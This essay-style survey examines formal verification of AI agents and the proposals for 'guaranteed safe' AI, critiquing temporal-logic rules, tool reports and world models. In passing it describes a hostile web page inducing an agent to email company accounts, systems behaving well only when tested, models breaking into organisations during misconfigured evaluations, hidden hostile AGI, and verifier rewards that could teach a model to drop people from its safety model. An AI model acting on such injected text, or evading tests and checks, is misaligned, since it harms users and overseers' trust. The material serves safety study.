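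Dantas and colleagues stress that composing agents changes the complexity class of model checking. Checking a formula of branching-time logic takes polynomial time for a single explicit model, but for agents that run concurrently it is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate descriptions. Checking concurrent agents may therefore take exponential time, which reflects the state explosion problem.

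Their cost table brings together theoretical bounds and the largest cases that anyone has reported:

| Check | Cost for one agent | Several agents | Largest reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton that monitors a running agent | Constant time per action | Not evaluated | Milliseconds per rule |
| Workflow graph combined with an automaton | Graph size × automaton size | Not evaluated | 5,000 nodes in under a second |
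| Linear temporal logic on a plan | Proportional to the model, exponential in the formula | Not applicable | 5 to 30 actions |
| Branching-time logic | Polynomial in the model | PSPACE-complete | None |
| Probabilistic logic on a Markov chain learned from past runs | Polynomial in the number of states | Not evaluated | Two application areas |

The second row slightly overstates the result, because only the structural checks were tested on the 5,000-node graph. The table also lists ATL with limited sight as undecidable without repeating the condition that the agents have perfect memory.

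Dantas and colleagues attribute the limit of 5 to 30 actions to a number of states that grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and they point out that a language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens at every step. But a rule about tool calls doesn't depend on individual tokens, and the backup automaton has three states however many calls the agent makes. The computation needed depends on how much information the checker's model has to store. If it stores separately whether each of 20 files has a backup, there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. Since the rule treats all files alike, the checker can instead follow one arbitrary file, and the result applies to every file.

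### From a sentence to a formula

The owner of the drive wanted to avoid losing data. The formula ¬delete W backup_ok allows the agent to back up the drive on Monday and then, on Wednesday, delete a file created on Tuesday. The version with matching paths is better, but it still lets the agent delete a file edited since the backup. A formula closer to the owner's wish would return a file to UNSAVED after every change.

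Specialists make such mistakes too. Xavier and colleagues include a rule that deployment requires approval, and write it as

`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

In their language, this means that each deployment must be followed by an approval before the next deployment. A workflow that deploys new software and asks for approval afterwards satisfies the rule, though a company presumably wants approval before deployment.

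One rule in the Agent-C paper is looser than the shop policy it formalises. The policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula, which Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation, accepts a refund if the payment method matches the original or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". A refund could therefore go to somebody else's gift card, unless the refund tool or another rule prevents this.

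A tester can find both gaps by checking the formula against short sequences it should reject, such as "deploy, approve" or a refund to a stranger's gift card. This takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of temporal logic, but the tester has to think of the right sequences.

Language models can draft the formulas, with uneven results. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o wrote planning problems with valid syntax 96.1% of the time and the right meaning 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. nl2spec, a 2023 tool for temporal logic, got 44.4% of its translations right by itself and 86.11% when a user helped resolve ambiguities. All these language models are old by now, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between valid syntax and correct meaning is the most likely to persist, because a program can check syntax, but checking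 meaning requires a correct version to compare with.

The plan may also need translating. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 turn plans written in English into input for the model checker NuSMV, together with a formula stating that the plan eventually reaches its goal. When the translation was usable, NuSMV correctly classified plans as valid or invalid in 95.89% of cases. The translation was unusable in 6.87% of all cases, and counting those as failures lowers the figure to about 89%. When GPT-5 judged the plans without a formal model, it was right in 99.59% of cases.

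On this test, formalising the plan made the answers worse. A fixed list of actions from a known starting point has only one run, so an exhaustive search could add little, and each translation could introduce new errors. Some of the generated models passed the check without fully representing the plan. A formal model does have the advantages that it produces a counterexample and that a person can inspect it, but the second helps only if someone does. Model checking should help more with plans that branch, such as when a backup may fail, but this test did not include any.

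### Tools that do something else

The automaton reads "backup succeeds" when the backup tool returns "success". Some tools return "success" as soon as they queue a job. If the job fails an hour later, the agent has already deleted the file, but the record of the session still complies with the rule.

Many agents also have a general tool for running shell commands, which can delete a file without any call to `delete`. The automaton treats the shell call as "any other call" and stays in UNSAVED. The verifier can forbid the shell tool, or run it under an account without permission to delete files, so that the operating system enforces the rule. Either option is much more reliable than trying to recognise every command that deletes something.

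Xavier and colleagues take tool names from the developer's declarations. Their program reports a tool node that declares no tools, but it can't check whether a declaration is accurate. In LangGraph workflows it recognises human approval steps by the word "human" in the node's name. It would therefore miss a step called `manager_approval` and accept one called `human_style_rewrite` that only runs a language model.

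Agent-C can avoid relying on a tool's own report, because its rules can query the tools' state directly through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. For the shared drive, such a function could check that a backup exists and is newer than the file. This is stronger evidence than a tool's report of "success", but it holds only if the developers' code is correct and nothing changes between the check and the deletion.

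A model of an agent's environment also includes the barriers meant to isolate the agent. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. No formal proof was involved, but the incident shows that an assumption of isolation can be false.

### Web pages and people

An agent that reads the web may receive any text, including text that someone wrote to redirect it. The proof of the backup rule still holds because it already allows the language model to request any call. A hostile page therefore can't cause a sequence of calls that the checker hasn't covered.

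The hostile page can still cause harm that the rule doesn't cover. If the agent also has an email tool, the page could induce it to send the company's accounts to a stranger, even while every deletion on the drive is backed up. The verifier could restrict the email tool to a list of approved addresses, which is easy to formalise. A rule against sending confidential information to outsiders is much harder to formalise, because someone has to define which texts are confidential, just as the designers of camera-based robots have to define which images show a person. If another language model makes that decision, the gate then contains an unverified component.

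People cause a similar difficulty, even in the example Kamath and colleagues use to introduce Agent-C. In that example, a formula requires the agent to find a customer by email address before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. The formula contains no condition on who is typing, so an impostor who knows a customer's email address and order number satisfies it and receives the order details. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems and found that only Agent-C even partly addresses whether the credentials an agent supplies are genuine.

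Human approval steps have the same limitation. A model checker can prove that every payment requires a person's approval. If that person receives 200 requests a day and approves them all without reading them, the proof is still correct, but the payments are no safer than without the approval step.

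## Proposals to verify general AI against a formal model of the world

The rules for the shared drive cover one agent and a few tools. Some researchers want to apply the same kind of check to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. Before a system could be used, its developer would have to supply a proof that it is safe, or a bound on the probability that it does harm, relative to an explicit model of the world.

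*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named this family of proposals. Seventeen people wrote it, including Seshia, Wing, Russell and Tegmark, so it comes partly from researchers who already knew how hard environments are to model.

The argument for these proposals starts from the weakness of testing. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Test results also go out of date, because the environment can change in response to the system. A million safe miles by a driverless car are weak evidence once other drivers get used to the car and start driving more aggressively around it.

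### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has the same parts as Wing's formula E, M ⊨ P. The *world model* is E, the *safety specification* is P, and the *verifier* is whatever establishes that the AI system M satisfies P in E. M may remain a black box.

Under this definition, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should over-approximate those effects where feasible. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. They also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that approaches the right value with more computation but may still be wrong when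 the computation stops.

They also grade world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if somebody managed to build it:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Human judges go by intuition |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Rules in plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
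| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms |
| 5 | None: the specification has to hold in every possible world | Formulas that an AI assembles from parts audited by people |
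| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for safety in a comprehensive sense |
| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in every context |

The two scales are separate, so Level 3 on one does not correspond to Level 3 on the other. The three-position model of the person at the crossing would reach Level 3 if traffic experts audited it. At Level 5, the person may do anything, so only a robot that never starts passes. Level 5 makes more sense for claims about a program, such as "this code never reads beyond the end of its buffer".

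Dalrymple and colleagues write that models built by hand would reach Level 4 or 5. That rating seems too high, because nobody derives a hand-written model of pedestrians from physics. But they expect a single system to mix levels, with strong models of its sensors and weaker models of the people around it.

Specifications get harder to write as the system's job becomes more general. Formalising "never give harmful advice" for a chatbot would require a very detailed world model, because harm depends on what people do with the advice. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. Dennis and colleagues took this approach with BDI agents, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box.

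### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in the subtitle of *Provably safe systems*, calling such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Their plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a formal proof that running it meets a given specification, and a small checker verifies the proof before the program runs. Checking a proof takes little computation, even when finding it is very hard, and the result doesn't depend on who found it. People could therefore use code written by an AI they distrust.

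Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that will not run any other code. They extend the idea to "provable contracts", in which secure hardware in a drone, a chip factory or a DNA synthesiser checks for compliance before the machine can act. They want a global standard that makes this compulsory for powerful hardware.

They expect that most of the deployed programs will not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. A network would discover a method, and other software would turn the method into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated process extracted a network's learned method for adding numbers and wrote it in Python. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. This is a result about M, but addition has an exact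 definition and involves no environment.

The first argument for the "only path" claim is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. That is true, but "provably impossible" means impossible if the model is right. An adversary can't break the theorem about the crossing, but it can look for something the model leaves out, such as a cyclist. The second argument is that malicious AI will very likely find a vulnerability wherever no proof of safety exists. Security engineers are sensible to assume this, though a system can be safe without anyone having proved it. If "guaranteed" means "mathematically proved", proof is the only path to a guarantee by definition.

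### Does physics supply the missing model?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Smith made a similar argument in 1985. Dickson's example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used PropCheck to verify that its onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

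In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replies that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity give complete rules for everything people ordinarily encounter, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits. Another commenter answers that these models rest on separate approximations, each suited to one application and corrected by experiment, and that nobody has derived even the freezing of water from quantum field theory without such approximations and corrections.

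Neither side of this dispute helps much in verifying the crossing robot. A cyclist obeys the laws of physics at any speed she chooses, so those laws do not rule out the jump from AWAY to IN. Verification requires information about who is coming down the street, which no theory of particles provides. Dalrymple and colleagues concede the general point in a footnote, where they say that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

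*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof might lapse when physicists revise their theories. That worry matters less for the same reason. An ordinary change in the city, such as a new cycle lane, is likely to make the proof lapse sooner.

### Missing data and cautious models

Dickson also objects that nobody could gather the data such a model needs. One claim to verify might be that a DNA synthesiser never produces anything harmful. He argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*,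 Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point and adds that biologists don't know what much of our RNA does.

These figures rule out a complete simulation, but a safety proof doesn't need one. The model of the person at the crossing, for example, doesn't represent the person's neurons. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend cautious, nondeterministic models of this kind for human behaviour in general.

This reply answers the objection when a cautious model still leaves the system something useful to do, as it does at the crossing. But a cautious model of biology would have to treat every unfamiliar sequence as possibly harmful, so the synthesiser could print only sequences already known to be safe. That would prevent the harm, and also much of the research that people buy these machines for.

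The other option is to prove a narrower claim. A reader of Dickson's post objects that he attacks a proposal to prove arbitrary DNA harmless, when the proponents also list more modest goals, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much easier to prove. The machine compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a verifier proves that no order on the list gets through, which requires no model of the human body. But the proof covers only the comparison. Biologists have to decide what belongs on the list, and a new virus that nobody has listed passes the check.

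Omohundro's main reply is that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to verify existing ones. He means mostly software and hardware, but designers can sometimes change the environment too. If a barrier closes the crossing to people before the robot starts, the proof no longer depends on a limit on how fast cyclists approach. It depends on the barrier working and nobody climbing over it, which engineers can test far more easily than the habits of a whole city. Of the proponents' replies, this one most reduces the problem of modelling the environment, but it is hard to apply to an AI whose purpose is to act among the general public.

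### How long a guarantee lasts

Dickson expects at best guarantees about rough approximations of the world, over short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model should include its own uncertainty, and give a formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model, the system is safe in the real world with probability at least

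(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For the crossing, if each step lasts two seconds and ε = 0.001, the guarantee falls below 50% after 693 steps, or about 23 minutes. To keep it at 99% for a day, ε must be no more than about one in 4.3 million. By the rule of 3/n for recordings, showing this with 95% confidence takes nearly 13 million independent steps without an error in the model, or about 300 days of film recorded under the same conditions.

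The formula is correct, and its guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable, as it should. However, it doesn't supply ε. It replaces the question of whether the model is right with the question of how often it is wrong, which is an improvement only if somebody can measure the error rate. That is especially hard for a capable AI. A planner that searches thousands of plans for the one that scores best in the model will favour plans that score well because of a mistake in the model, so the model may be wrong much more often along the chosen path than in recordings.

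A guarantee can also lapse because the machine changes. A customer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser has no simple way to check that the machine on the bench has the circuits the proof describes and no hidden alterations. Dickson concludes that such proofs would have to come with intensive and continuous physical inspection. The problem is worse for a chatbot on someone else's server. Hardware that accepts only code with a valid proof would help with changes to the software, but someone must still inspect the hardware.

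### What AI can contribute

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do most of the proving. Omohundro cites experts who predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. A language-model agent has already written machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries, which shows that AI can take over much of this work and substantially answers the objection that verification takes too much labour. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This theoretical barrier looks weaker in practice, because the result concerns the worst case and engineers solve large NP-complete problems every day when they check chips.

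Dickson grants that AI will help with proofs, but he objects that the difficult steps, modelling and specification, come earlier, and that an AI equal to a human expert would only join the many experts who have worked on them for decades. He underrates what a very large number of fast experts could do. Still, expertise cannot replace some of the missing observations. For example, a million expert modellers could not learn how often cyclists come past if they had only film from a quiet night.

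Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more ambitious reply, that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument has two gaps. The AI's knowledge may be in a form nobody can read or audit. Also, a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, whereas an attacker needs to predict the world only along the one plan it carries out.

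They also give the usual reply to Smith, that every approach depends on assumptions about the world and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This reply doesn't show that the model is accurate enough to support a strong guarantee.

### Harm somewhere else

One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts proof-carrying code but doubts that it can prove a program harmless. A verifier can prove that a program is secure against anything an attacker sends to it. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server elsewhere on the internet by sending it a series of ordinary requests. The proof would need a description of every system the program might reach, including bugs that nobody has found. The environment problem is already severe in this example, even though the environment is all software and so consists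 of exact code.

Omohundro's answer is to protect the other systems by making infrastructure safe against AI attacks, with software that has no security holes and hardware that leaks no signals. If every server had a proof of its own security, nobody would need to prove that visiting programs are harmless. This addresses the problem for each protected system, because the environment model can let the attacker send anything, but it leaves out whatever remains unprotected. Another commenter suggests that a hostile AGI could build its own factories underground or in space. Omohundro agrees that a hidden AI is potentially a huge problem, and says that his designs for a safe end state require all AIs to run on one proven infrastructure. The guarantee would then depend on worldwide enforcement, which a theorem cannot provide.

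### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched and first directed. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original aim was to demonstrate AI that works in critical sectors under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". In 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were starting work on quantitative guarantees for such uses. Since then, the programme has changed a great deal:

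| Part | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates | Continues, with a wider scope and more money |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop AI for the gatekeeper workflow | Cancelled; the money went to the tools |
| Applications | Physical systems such as energy networks, in two phases | Phase one runs to completion, ARIA dropped phase two, and the new focus is cybersecurity |

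In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected, so the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded him as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. *Safeguarded AI* also states that events had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper cannot protect against people who can get the same abilities without it.

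The programme now backs eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Under ARIA's rules for the call, teams must state their threat models and assumptions, and a separate team will attack each verified system. This is a sound precaution, because the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified software were mostly in the assumptions behind the proofs.

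ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because of its urgency, but the choice also makes the environment easier to model. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for the connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. The model of a firewall's environment can allow an attacker to send any sequence of bytes, and the firewall can still do its job. No comparably permissive model exists for a robot on a street or for a chatbot's effect on its users.

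Much of the rest is still an aim. Ammann wants a common language for systems with discrete, continuous, random and learned parts, and a database that stores a theorem only if a proof comes with it. ARIA reports that a team led by the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built a library of mathematical models of its processes. The best evidence that verified software can withstand attack comes from HACMS, an earlier project of the American defence research agency DARPA. Components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel held up against sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter.

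Ammann acknowledges two of the difficulties that critics raise. She lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof refers to a particular system and not another, which is Dickson's point about the machine on the bench. She also suggests that verifiers may have to settle for consistency instead of correctness in climate modelling, epidemiology and similar fields, as Smith recommended for all proofs about programs.

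### World models that agents keep revising

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Florent Delgrange proposes that agents keep learning a checkable model of their environment and track how far they can trust each part of the model.

Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, it identifies a rarely used shortcut as faster. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data. Later, a blocked corridor makes the old model wrong. A language model then writes a new one in PRISM's input language, and a probabilistic model checker tests it against the specification. If there are counterexamples, the language model uses them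 to revise the new model. The robot tries out the resulting policy, gathers new observations and repeats the cycle.

For changes to the policy, he builds on a method called safe policy improvement. The agent keeps every model that is consistent with its data, and accepts a new policy only if it can show that the policy does no worse than the old one under all of them. At least one of the models has to be accurate, as with Fulton and Platzer's candidate models. Even then, the method guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the old one, so a robot that starts with a dangerous policy may keep it.

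The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiments. The results it cites concern separate parts of the plan. Estimates of a learned model's error tend to be overcautious and assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution. Safe policy improvement works for small problems with a list of states and plenty of recorded data. A 2026 extension to deep networks provides the theory but not yet a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions. Delgrange also warns that the language model may write inconsistent programs, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that small errors may grow from one revision to the next.

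Marking unfamiliar places as uncertified addresses part of the environment problem, because the agent no longer treats a lack of data as evidence of safety. This works for gaps the agent can detect in its own records, but it can't use those records to detect a variable missing from its model, such as ice.

Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification and penalising it for counterexamples. This could train it to leave out the people who might be harmed, as in the quiet-night model of the crossing, because that is the easiest way to make a safety property hold. The reward would have to depend at least as much on whether the programs predict what the robot later observes.
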